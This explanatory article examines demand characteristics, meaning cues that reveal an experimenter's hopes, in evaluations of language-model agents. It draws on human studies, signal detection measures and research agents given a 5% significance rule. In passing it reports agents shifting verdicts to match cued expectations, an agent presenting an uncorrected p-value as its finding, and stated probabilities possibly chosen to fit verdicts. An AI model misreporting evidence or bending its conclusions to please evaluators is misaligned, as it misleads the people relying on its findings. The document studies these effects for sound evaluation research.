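# Demand characteristics in evaluations of language-model agents: when labelled thresholds change what agents do

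## What are demand characteristics, and how large are they in people?

Demand characteristics are cues in a study that reveal what the experimenter expects and may thereby change how the subject behaves. The idea comes from psychology, where it has been a concern since around 1960. A person who guesses what the experimenter expects can produce that result even if the process under study plays no part in it. Evaluators face a similar problem when they tell a language-model agent what standard to apply and then check whether its behaviour changes.

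Suppose an evaluator gives an agent the same 200 files in two separate runs and asks it to approve those that are fit for use. The instructions ask for a "lenient" review in one run and a "strict" review in the other. The agent approves 150 files in the lenient run and 110 in the strict run. It may have applied a higher standard in the strict run and rejected the 40 most doubtful files of the 150. Or it may have taken the word "strict" as a sign that the evaluator expected fewer approvals, and approved fewer with little regard to which files they were. The totals are consistent with both explanations. The agent has not misbehaved in either case, since a user who asks for a strict review presumably wants fewer approvals. But the evaluator can report that the agent adjusts its judgement of the evidence to the standard only if the first explanation is correct.

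A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act over several steps, for example by opening files, running code and reading the results. The prompt is the text that the model receives, including its instructions. An evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model or agent a task, records what it does and draws a conclusion about how it behaves more generally. A decision standard is the amount of evidence or confidence required before the agent acts, approves or reports a finding. It can be given in words, such as "strict", or as a number, such as "5% significance".

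### Orne's "good subject"

The term goes back to Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School. To test whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does, he needed a task that people who were not hypnotised would refuse, and he had trouble finding one. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes giving subjects a stack of some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and telling them to keep working until he returned. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. In a harsher version, a card told subjects to tear each finished sheet into at least thirty-two pieces and start on the next, and most still went on for hours. They said afterwards that they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar. Orne also reports asking casual acquaintances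 to do five push-ups. Those asked to do it as a favour usually replied "Why?", while those who had first agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?"

Orne acknowledges that these were informal pilots with three or four people per group. He used them to argue that people who volunteer for an experiment want it to succeed and want to have been useful, so they try to be a "good subject" by working out the hypothesis and behaving in a way that confirms it. He defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These cues include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, a subject who takes the same test before and after a treatment can see that the experimenter expects a change.

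A later experiment by Orne and Scheibe is closer to the case of the two file reviews, because it varied the cues and kept the conditions the same. At the time, researchers were reporting striking effects of sensory deprivation. Orne and Scheibe had people sit for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so there was very little sensory deprivation. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button within reach. Ten control subjects spent the same four hours without the button and were told they were controls. The two groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, six of them significantly at the 10% level, and a test on the combined ranks gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.001. The sample was small and the 10% level is lenient. Still, the physical conditions were identical, so the difference must have come from what the subjects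 believed about their situation.

Orne suspected that the most potent cues convey a study's purpose without being obvious. A subject who becomes fully aware of what the experimenter hopes to find may try so hard to be honest that the bias reverses, so Orne did not think that stronger cues always produce more compliance. He thought no design could remove the cues altogether, and proposed measuring them. In one of his techniques, the researcher explains the whole procedure to people who never undergo it, and asks what they think it is meant to show and how they would have behaved. If their answers match the behaviour of the real subjects, demand characteristics become a plausible explanation, though Orne called this an approximation and not a proof.

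### Neighbouring effects and the steps in between

Demand characteristics are easy to confuse with Hawthorne effects and social desirability bias. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, reserve "Hawthorne effect" for changes in behaviour that come from knowing that one is being observed, whatever the observer hopes to see. Social desirability bias is a pull towards answers that people in general approve of, which may not be the answers the researcher wants. In the file review, an agent might become more cautious because it recognises the set-up as a test, which would be the counterpart of a Hawthorne effect. (Researchers who study language models call this recognition evaluation awareness.) It might also reject files because caution looks responsible. Either habit could lower approvals equally under both wordings and leave the gap of forty files unchanged,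 whereas a reaction to what "strict" implies about the evaluator's hopes would produce the gap.

There is some evidence that social desirability and compliance are distinct in people. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, cite an experiment in which Nichols and Maner told participants the hypothesis at the outset. Participants who scored higher on a measure of social desirability were less likely to behave in line with the hypothesis. In the interview afterwards, none of the participants admitted to knowing the hypothesis, although all of them had heard it, so simply asking subjects what they knew can be unreliable.

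Corneille and Lush divide the path from cue to behaviour into three steps: knowledge, motivation and strategy. Participants may guess the hypothesis correctly, guess wrongly, or form no view. Those who have a guess may want to support the hypothesis or work against it, and those who want to help but have guessed wrongly can damage the result they are trying to support. Participants then need a strategy for meeting what the situation seems to require. They may fake a response or deliberately imagine their way into a real one. They may also produce a real experience without noticing that they are producing it, which Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control. In one study they describe, people had to say whether a sample of distilled water contained salt, and about 30% later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt in it.

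The third step, as Corneille and Lush develop it, concerns human experience and has little bearing on software. The general scheme is still useful, because it shows that a cue changes a result only if the subject notices it, reads it correctly, is inclined to go along, and has some way of producing the expected behaviour. The human studies find that each of these conditions can fail.

### How far cues move people

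The largest measurement of the effect comes from economics. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) reports seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants in total. The experiments covered eleven standard games and preference tasks, including dividing money with a stranger, choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and working at a dull task with or without pay. The researchers deliberately told some groups that they wanted higher responses and others that they wanted lower ones. In the weak version, they said they expected participants who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, or less. In the strong version, they said that participants would "do us a favor" by doing so. The difference between the two groups' responses indicates how far such cues can shift behaviour. Under certain assumptions,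 the two sets of responses also bound what people would have done without a cue.

In the journal version, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) put the average distance under the weak hints at 0.13 standard deviations, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely participants' choices spread. According to a World Bank blog post summarising that version, this distance was not statistically distinguishable from zero in most tasks, and the average under the strong requests was 0.6. The effects varied a good deal between tasks. In the 2017 paper, the strong requests moved paid effort by about 0.25 standard deviations and the amount returned by the second player in a trust game by a full standard deviation. Only around 5% of participants did the opposite of what the researchers had asked. From the effort task, de Quidt and colleagues estimate that participants valued pleasing the experimenter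 about as much as a 20% rise in pay.

Merely stating the hypothesis therefore has little effect, while openly asking for a particular response has considerably more. The World Bank post also notes that the setting was mild. Participants in the dictator game divided one dollar, never met the researchers, and had no reason to think their answers would affect how anyone treated them later. Field studies in which people receive large grants after repeated visits from officials may give them much stronger reasons to please.

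A cue can distort a comparison when it differs between the arms of an experiment. If it raises giving by a dollar in both arms, the difference between them is still correct. de Quidt and colleagues give the example of a person who would give $4 of $10 whether or not the recipient knows she is making a choice. If she infers that the experimenter wants generosity in one version and selfishness in the other, she may give $5 in the first and nothing in the second, and the experimenter will measure a $5 effect when the true effect is zero.

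Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis distorts comparisons of this kind. They repeated five well-known political science designs in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. One design asked whether people prefer a news item when it comes from an outlet friendly to their party, and another whether they are harsher towards a welfare recipient described as lazy than towards one described as unlucky. They told a random part of the sample the purpose of the study beforehand. On average, the treatment effects in this group were no different from those among respondents who were not told. They then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by about five, though the second increase was only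 borderline significant. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, the bonus had no detectable effect.

Many respondents failed to recognise a hypothesis they had read minutes before. Among those given no hint, a third could pick the right hypothesis from a list. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis explicitly raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points, depending on the experiment. Mummolo and Peterson add that even respondents who want to help see only one version of the questionnaire, so they would have to work out what the other version looks like to know which answer helps.

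Two later studies found mostly similar results. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed about the study but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) considered a researcher trying to falsify a result, and used the strong "favor" wording to push responses up in one condition and down in the other. They tested 236 undergraduates, 756 workers on Mechanical Turk and 732 people on Prolific, a similar platform. In one task, students decided how much of $20 to give to a food bank, and in one condition the experimenters doubled each gift. Across all the students, the doubling raised what the food bank received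 by $8.62. When the wording discouraged giving in the doubled condition and encouraged it in the other, the difference was $6.20. The opposed requests did not remove or reverse any effect with a clear direction in any of the three groups.

Winichakul and colleagues also tested whether people are less patient with money when the earlier payment falls today rather than tomorrow. Earlier research had found no difference, but in the two online samples the opposing requests produced a statistically significant one. The shifts in behaviour were small, and each sample, with over 700 people, was large enough to detect them.

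Effects also vary widely between studies. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies and finds a mean shift of 0.21 towards the hypothesis, on a scale close to standard deviations. Its predicted range for a new study runs from 0.46 against the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it, which is consistent with Orne's remark that cues can backfire. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in economics and conclude that good design normally deals with the problem, and that deliberate cues can bound it where doubts remain. That seems fair for the online games and surveys that make up most of the recent evidence, but the meta-analysis gives reason to be more careful about any single experiment in psychology.

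### Why the human results do not settle the matter for models

All of these experiments studied people, and much of what kept the effects small in people is missing in a language model. The clearest example is inattention, since a model receives the whole prompt as input and a one-word standard in a short instruction is hard to overlook. De Quidt and colleagues found some evidence that more attentive participants responded more strongly to their requests, which suggests that close reading increases the effect. Participants in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys were also protected by the difficulty of working out what the researchers expected. This difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that reads "strict", because it can tell that it is expected to approve fewer files without knowing the other condition, and approving fewer files takes no skill.

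Willingness to comply also differs. Orne's subjects complied out of respect for science, but many online workers made no effort to comply. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so some readiness to comply is built in.

In the file review, the word "strict" is both the treatment and the cue, so an evaluator can't remove the cue without also removing the standard. In the human studies, researchers stated the hypothesis in an extra sentence, which they could add or leave out without changing the treatment. "Lenient" and "strict" also push in opposite directions, as the requests did in the worst case that Winichakul and colleagues constructed. In that case, large samples turned small shifts into false positives, and agent evaluations can have large samples too, since running an agent thousands of times often costs little.

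Research that uses language models in place of human subjects gives some direct reason for caution. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on their use in economics, cites work by Cui, Li and Zhou in which models answering psychology experiments appeared to yield more falsely significant findings than people do, though faults in the simulation other than demand characteristics could produce that result. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) describes a problem with blinding, the usual remedy in human research, which keeps subjects from knowing which condition they are in. Unlike a human subject, a simulated one is created by the prompt. If the prompt does not mention the experiment, a change in the treatment can also change what the model assumes about everything left unstated. Showing a simulated shopper a higher price may change the kind of shop or shopper the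 model simulates. The problem may be milder for an agent that reviews real files, because less is left unstated.

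## What could an agent be responding to when it follows a labelled threshold?

A labelled threshold is a decision standard that the evaluator states to the agent as a number, a name such as "strict", or both. If an agent approves fewer files after the evaluator raises such a threshold, the change has at least four possible explanations.

The agent may estimate how strong the evidence for each file is and approve the file if the estimate meets the threshold. If its decisions change with the threshold for this reason, the change shows genuine sensitivity.

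The agent may instead read the label as a general instruction to say yes less often. It would then treat "strict" like "be careful" and become more reluctant about every file, without applying any particular threshold value.

The agent may also infer the evaluator's hypothesis. If the files sit in a folder called "strict_condition", the agent can guess that the evaluator is comparing conditions and expects fewer approvals in this one, and it can then approve fewer. The folder name is an experimenter-intent cue, meaning any part of a prompt, file or tool output that lets a model infer the purpose of the test or the hoped-for result.

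Finally, the agent may be reproducing the usual results of such studies, since its training text includes many published experiments. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns that a model that succeeds on a familiar test may be retrieving similar examples from its training data. An agent trained on many reports of stricter standards lowering approvals could likewise reproduce that pattern.

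Demand compliance occurs when an agent changes its decisions because of what the wording suggests the experimenter wants, regardless of the evidence in the case. This includes cases where the agent treats "strict" as a request for fewer approvals and cases where it works out the hypothesis. Recall of a published result is a separate source of error, because an agent can recall the result without inferring what this experimenter wants.

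### What each explanation predicts

An evaluator can vary the number, the label and the wording one at a time. Changing "strict: at least 0.6" to "strict: at least 0.8" varies only the number, and changing it to "lenient: at least 0.6" varies only the label. If changing only the label changes the agent's behaviour, that change in behaviour is called a label effect.

| What the agent does | The number changes, the label stays | The label changes, the number stays | The wording changes, the meaning stays |
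|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each case with the threshold | The cut-off moves to the new number, and only cases between the two numbers switch | No change | No change |
| Reads the label as a general instruction | Little change, unless the number itself sounds strict or lenient | Approvals rise or fall overall | The effect lasts while the new words sound equally strict, and fades if they sound neutral |
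| Infers the hypothesis | Approvals move in the direction the new number suggests, by an amount that need not match it | Approvals move in the direction the label suggests | The effect lasts while the agent can still guess the purpose |
| Recalls earlier studies | Approvals follow the familiar result, and track the number only where past studies did | A familiar label brings out the familiar result | The effect fades as the wording becomes less like that of published studies |

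These predictions are harder to tell apart in practice because a number can also act as a label. An agent can respond to "at least 0.95" because it sounds demanding, without comparing anything with 0.95. A response to the number is therefore weak evidence that the agent is using it as a threshold, unless the agent's behaviour changes at that value.

The wording test has a different weakness, because models often react to changes that should not matter. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg in which replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier researchers had attributed to the models. An agent that compares cases with the threshold under one wording may fail to do so under another because it handles the second wording badly. If an effect disappears after a paraphrase, the evaluator knows that it depends on the wording, but not why.

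Inferring the hypothesis and recalling the published result are the hardest two explanations to tell apart, because both are most likely when the agent recognises the test. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment that tries to separate them by varying the task's framing and content. Some prompts name the experiment, for example by telling the agent that it is taking part in a replication of Asch's conformity study, in which people heard others give wrong answers about the lengths of lines. Other prompts present the same task as routine work. The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure, such as matching strings of symbols instead of lines. If an effect appears only with the textbook content, that suggests recall. If it requires the name but persists with the invented content, that suggests the agent is responding to what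 it thinks the experiment is for, although the name can also prompt recall of the published result. The researchers note that they cannot verify that their invented material is absent from any model's training data.

### Ten cases and two thresholds

Suppose an agent reviews ten cases, and its confidence that it should act is 0.50 in the first, 0.55 in the second, and so on up to 0.95. The evaluator tells it to act when its confidence is at least 0.6. An agent that follows the rule acts on eight cases. When the evaluator raises the threshold to 0.8, the agent acts on four. Its decision changes only in the cases at 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75.

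An agent that simply becomes more cautious may also go from eight actions to four, but it can drop any four cases. It might drop those at 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 and still act on the one at 0.65. Both this agent and the rule-follower act on 80% of cases under the lower threshold and 40% under the higher one, so the difference appears only when their decisions are compared case by case. There are 70 ways to drop four cases out of eight, and only one matches the rule, so an agent that dropped four at random would match it about once in 70 attempts.

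The direction of the switches is less informative. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) told agents to apply a 5% significance level to simulated data with no real pattern. One hundred paired decisions switched from a positive finding to a non-positive one, and none switched the other way. An agent following the rule and one that was merely cautious would both produce this result.

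A cautious agent might also drop its weakest cases first, and then its ten decisions could match the rule-follower's. The evaluator can tell the two apart by trying more thresholds. At 0.7 the rule-follower acts on six cases, while an agent that takes the threshold only as a signal to be more careful might act on a different number.

All this assumes that the evaluator knows how confident the agent is in each case, and that the threshold hasn't changed that confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, addressed this by measuring confidence before introducing a threshold. They gave four language models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and derived each model's confidence in an answer from the probability it assigned to that answer. They later repeated the questions and told the models to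 abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

For GPT-4o, the threshold alone predicted abstention only weakly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11 (a measure of fit that is zero when a predictor adds nothing). Adding confidence scores measured before the model had seen any threshold raised it to 0.24. These scores therefore helped predict which questions the model would later abstain on, which would not happen if it abstained at random. Confidence measured in the same run as the threshold could not be used for this test because it already reflected the instruction.

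This is good evidence that the model sorts cases by confidence, but weaker evidence that the stated number sets the cut-off. When GPT-4o was 80% confident in an answer, the fitted curve has it abstaining half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%. An agent following the rule exactly would keep answering until the threshold passed 80%. Of the four models, only DeepSeek gave its own confidence and the stated threshold roughly equal weight.

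Wording also made a large difference to one model. The instruction written for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%, so they chose the wording partly because it produced the expected response to the threshold. This choice did not guarantee that Gemma would abstain first on the questions it was least confident about, but its confidence did predict when it abstained under the new wording.

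### Discrimination and criterion

Researchers often summarise yes-or-no decisions with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. It requires the evaluator to know which cases really warrant action. The hit rate, H, is the share of those cases in which the agent acts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the remaining cases in which it acts anyway. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is a standard guide to the calculations. The two measures needed here are:

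d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is zero when the agent acts equally often on both kinds of case, and grows as the agent tells them apart better. Textbooks call d′ "sensitivity", which is not the same as genuine sensitivity. The criterion, c, is positive when the agent leans towards no and negative when it leans towards yes.

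Suppose that 100 of the 200 files in the earlier review are fit for use. The totals of 150 and 110 approvals could then break down as follows.

| Run | Fit files approved | Unfit files approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 60 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Strict, if the agent drops the files with the weakest evidence | 75 | 35 | 1.06 | −0.14 |
| Strict, if the agent drops files at random | 66 | 44 | 0.56 | −0.13 |

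Dropping files at random cuts d′ by almost half, so these measures can expose an agent that ignores the evidence when it rejects files. If the agent drops the files with the weakest evidence, d′ hardly changes and c rises. This is close to a pure change of criterion, as we should expect from an agent that is sensitive to a higher threshold. But an agent that guessed the evaluator wanted fewer approvals could produce the same figures by rejecting the files it already thought weakest. H and F show which kinds of file the agent approved, but not why it began to require more evidence.

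In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues criticise a similar mistake in research on human perception, the common assumption that a change in c alone must come from a person's decision strategy. They simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards. Their simulated observers judged lines of 5 cm and 7 cm and always called a line long if it appeared to exceed 6 cm. The tails made lines appear 13% longer or shorter, which changed c but not d′, even though the observers' rule stayed the same. By analogy, "strict" might make an agent demand more of each file or make every file look worse to it, and c would rise in both cases.

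*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of such shifts in language models. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and the researchers varied only the accompanying account of how an assistant had supposedly checked its work. As this account became more elaborate, the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected rose from 39% to 60%. The criterion moved towards rejection, while discrimination (d′) stayed roughly level, between 2.25 and 2.68. The models caught nearly every bad recommendation throughout, which left little room to measure changes in discrimination. The added text also described work rather than stating a threshold, so the study shows only that wording can move the criterion when the evidence stays the same.

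Chen and colleagues looked beyond d′ and c to the reasons the models gave for wrong rejections. In about 60% of these rejections, the stated reason was that the model could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated this explanation and reduced wrong rejections. However, in three of the five models, wrong rejections still became more common as the account grew more elaborate, so the original shift had more than one source.

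The formulas also assume that the evidence has the same spread for both kinds of case. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found a wider spread for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions. When the spreads differ, an agent that only raises its criterion can appear to discriminate better or worse. For example, if the spread for unfit files is 0.6 times the spread for fit ones, a stricter criterion that lowers z(F) by 0.5 lowers z(H) by only 0.3. The calculated d′ rises by 0.2, although the agent reads the evidence as before.

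### Is it wrong to obey the label?

One objection to this line of inquiry is that agents are supposed to follow the standard they receive, and users can convey that standard only through wording. If a user writes just "strict", with no number, the agent has no value to compare anything with, and treating the word as a general request for caution may be the most sensible reading.

The objection is right about the agent's conduct, but an evaluator can go wrong by inferring a general disposition from it. Suppose the evaluator sees approvals fall under "strict" and reports that the agent is careful with weak evidence. A company then uses the agent on its own files without stating any standard. The test showed that approvals fall when someone asks for strictness, which the company has not done. Lin points out more generally that an evaluation whose prompt specifies the task too strongly may measure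 instruction-following instead of the model's own dispositions. A vague prompt can also mislead, since the model may calculate expected values when the researcher meant to measure its aversion to risk.

Rule-following and demand compliance can both come from a willingness to obey, but they differ in what changes the agent's decision. A rule-follower changes its decision when the evidence or the stated value changes enough to move the case across the threshold. An agent showing demand compliance changes its decision when the wording suggests a different wish, even if the value and the evidence stay the same. This difference matters to the user because an agent that interprets "at least 0.8" as "be careful" may refuse a case at 0.95 and act on one at 0.65, and the total number of actions can still look right.

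An agent that applies a threshold of 0.8 without error has shown only that it can use a stated threshold. It may still act on a confidence of 0.55 when nobody gives it a threshold.

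## What happened when research agents were given a 5% standard of evidence?

Liu compares agents that set their own standard of evidence with the same agents given a stated one. The agents look for variables that predict monthly financial returns. Because the returns are simulated, Liu knows whether any variable predicts them and can count both false positives and correct detections.

### The agents' own standard

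In each run, the agent receives 700 months of returns and eight candidate predictors with their names removed. It has up to 40 calls to run code and test forecasting models. Its task is to find a model that will forecast later returns better than the expanding historical mean, a benchmark that predicts the average of all past returns. The agent then gives one of three verdicts: its model will beat the benchmark, its model will not, or there is no predictability and it stops. Only the first counts as a positive conclusion.

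In the 110 null samples, none of the eight predictors is related to future returns, so every positive conclusion is a false positive. In other samples, one predictor is related to future returns, and the strength of the relation is measured by R², the share of the variation in returns that the predictor explains. R² is 1% in the 80 samples with the strongest relation. For comparison, Liu ran a conventional test on the same samples. It checks each of the eight predictors and the average return over the past 12 months at the 5% significance level, and corrects for making nine checks. A procedure that works at the 5% level should report a pattern in no more than 5% of the cases where there is none.

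The original instructions did not ask the agents to keep to 5% and let them decide how much evidence was enough. In the null samples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a positive conclusion 34% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra 44%, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller model that anyone can download, 35%. The conventional test did so 8% of the time.

When a predictor with an R² of 1% was present, Opus detected it in 74% of samples, Sol in 57%, Terra in 84% and Qwen in 44%, against 56% for the test. Opus and Terra also reported a predictor far more often than the test when there was none, so Liu loosened the test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's. With the looser level set from fresh simulations, the test's detection rate was 3 to 10 percentage points higher than those of the three commercial agents. With the level set from the agents' own samples, the same three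 agents ranged from 1 point behind the test to 11 points ahead. The confidence intervals for these six differences all include zero, so there is no clear difference between the test and the commercial agents. Qwen was well behind the test by both methods.

### One added sentence

Liu then instructed the three commercial agents to answer that their model beats the benchmark only if they would reject, at the 5% significance level, the hypothesis that returns are unpredictable out of sample (in data not used to fit the model), "taking into account every specification you evaluated". A specification is one particular version of a model. Liu also reran Sol and Terra without this added instruction, in case OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime, so their rates below differ slightly from those above. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

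| | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Detection at R² = 1%, no rule | Detection at R² = 1%, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% (25–43) | 3% (1–8) | 74% (63–82) | 45% (35–56) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% (14–28) | 0% (0–3) | 59% (48–69) | 6% (3–14) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% (32–50) | 1% (0–5) | 71% (61–80) | 15% (9–24) |
| Conventional test | 8% | – | 56% | – |

False positives almost disappeared, but Sol and Terra also stopped detecting most of what they had detected before. For Opus, the interval for the false positive rate reaches 8%, so Liu leaves open whether the instruction holds the rate at 5%.

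Random variation between runs cannot explain the change. Liu ran 40 of the samples three times under the original instructions, and two runs on the same sample disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Such variation would flip some verdicts in each direction, but every verdict that changed in the null samples moved away from a positive conclusion. The agents did not give up either. All of them returned a verdict in every null sample, and the number that stopped with a finding of no predictability fell from 32 to 3 for Opus, from 25 to 0 for Sol and from 54 to 43 for Terra.

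### Stricter, or worse at telling the cases apart?

Liu does not report discrimination (d′) or the criterion (c), so the values below are calculated separately from the study's counts. Sol had no false positives under the rule, and the formula has no finite value for a rate of zero. The calculation therefore uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to every count of positive conclusions and 1 to every total number of samples, which turns Sol's 0 out of 110 into 0.5 out of 111.

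| | d′, no rule | d′, 5% rule | c, no rule | c, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.05 | 1.73 | −0.10 | 0.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.31 | 2.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.78 | 1.19 | −0.16 | 1.61 |
| Conventional test | 1.52 | – | 0.61 | – |

Sol's discrimination (d′) stayed near 1.1 while its criterion rose from 0.31 to 2.05. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the 5% standard made Sol much stricter without changing its ability to tell the cases apart. Sol also became stricter than a 5% false-positive rate requires. With a d′ of 1.05 and a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, it would have detected about 28% of the real predictors instead of 6%.

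The results look less favourable against Liu's own benchmark. A conventional test set to a false-positive rate of 1% detects about 25% of predictors at this strength, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.65. Sol detected 6% and Terra 15%, so by this comparison Sol rejected real signals that a strict test would have kept. Opus did better, detecting 45%, compared with about 39% for a test set to Opus's false-positive rate of 3.8% in the 80 ordinary null samples.

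The interpretation of Sol's result depends on its true false-positive rate, which could be anything up to about 3% given zero false positives in 110 null samples. If the true rate is 3%, Sol's d′ under the rule is only about 0.35, and the sentence removed most of its ability to discriminate. If the true rate is 0.1%, its d′ is about 1.6. By the same formula, a conventional test with a 0.1% false-positive rate would detect only about 7%, so Sol's 6% would not be unusual. The table's value of 1.12 falls between these values mainly because the correction added half a false positive. Distinguishing a true rate of 1% from one of 0.1% would require several hundred more null samples.

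Terra has the same problem, with only one false positive under the rule. Opus's d′ rose, which suggests that it gave up false positives more readily than real detections, as an agent that weighs the evidence should. But that estimate rests on only three false positives.

### Which part of the sentence had the effect?

Liu tested one threshold value in one wording. No agent was given a level of 1% or 20%, and none was asked to be cautious without a number. We therefore cannot tell whether the agents would have been more lenient at 20%, or whether they mostly read "5% significance level" as an instruction to be careful.

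The sentence also contains two instructions, to use a 5% standard and to count every specification, and the second may matter more. In 51% of the 80 ordinary null samples, the best of the eight predictors was significant at the 5% level before any correction for having tried eight. An agent that already used a 5% standard, but ignored how many models it had tried, would have reported a pattern in about half of the samples. Terra did so in 42%. Perhaps the agents were already using a standard of about 5%, and the fall came from the instruction to count every specification.

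Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) provide some support for this in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, and asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" from each trial. Sol led with a result at p ≤ 0.05 in 88 of 100 trials. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect.) In all 88 reports, Sol applied some correction for multiple testing, and it counted a median of 312 tests, but the p-value it returned for its finding was never the corrected one. If Sol works similarly on Liu's task, it may already have had a corrected figure and followed the added sentence's instruction to base its verdict on that figure, which would be ordinary rule-following.

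A thorough correction for multiple tests would also reduce detection. Over 700 months, a predictor with an R² of 1% produces a t-statistic of about 2.7 on average. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. By a rough calculation, a test corrected for 40 specifications would detect about 28% of such predictors, and one corrected for 300 would detect about 13%. Terra's 15% is in this range, though Sol's 6% is lower. The reference to out-of-sample predictability could have lowered detection further, since an agent that set some months aside for its own check had fewer left to work with. So a low detection rate does not show that an agent ignored the evidence and reacted only to the tone of the instruction. Liu kept full transcripts of the runs, which readers could use to check whether each verdict followed from the agent's own corrected result.

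The agents also stated a probability that their model would beat the benchmark, and these probabilities complicate the idea that the 5% sentence changed only the reporting standard. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents without the sentence, they gave a positive conclusion exactly when the stated probability was at least 0.5. With the sentence, conclusions still followed this pattern in 557 of 570 runs, even though there were 210 fewer positive conclusions than in the matching runs without it. If only the reporting standard had risen, many runs would have broken the pattern, because an agent could believe that its model had a 60% chance of winning and still decline to give a positive conclusion when the evidence fell short of 5% significance.

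The sentence must therefore have also lowered the stated probabilities. The agents may have tested more carefully and concluded that their models were worse than they had thought, or they may have picked probabilities to fit their verdicts. Either way, the stated probabilities are not an independent check on whether the agents compared their evidence with the threshold.

Liu also had a fixed statistical test make the final decision instead of the agent. Each agent submitted its forecasting model, and the test compared the forecasts with the benchmark over 360 later months that the agent never saw. This gave positive results in at most 5% of null samples and detected 25–28% of predictors at R² = 1% for the commercial agents. When the agents applied the 5% rule themselves, detection ranged from 6% for Sol to 45% for Opus. The narrow range under the fixed test suggests that the agents' models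 were about equally good and that the large differences came from how each agent interpreted or applied the rule. The comparison is loose because the fixed test used different months of data. Liu notes that this method works only if the later months are independent of those the agent used.

### Sentences about earlier research

In a separate experiment, Liu changed the agents' conclusions without stating a decision standard. Liu gave each commercial agent the same 160 samples under three sets of instructions. One was neutral, one added that prior research points to a genuine signal, and one added that prediction is very unlikely to work. The samples included null cases and cases where the predictor had an R² of up to 2%.

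| Positive conclusions | Sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The gap between the optimistic and sceptical versions is 29 points for Opus, 40 for Sol and 53 for Terra. These gaps are about as large as many of the changes that followed the 5% sentence, so an agent's conclusions can change a lot without a threshold. The optimistic sentence also increased positive conclusions in the null samples.

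Not all of this should be attributed to demand effects, because a statement about prior research is evidence as well as a hint about what the experimenter hopes to find. A human analyst who learns that earlier studies found a signal has good reason to accept weaker support from the new data. The 5% sentence, by contrast, gives no information about whether the returns are predictable.

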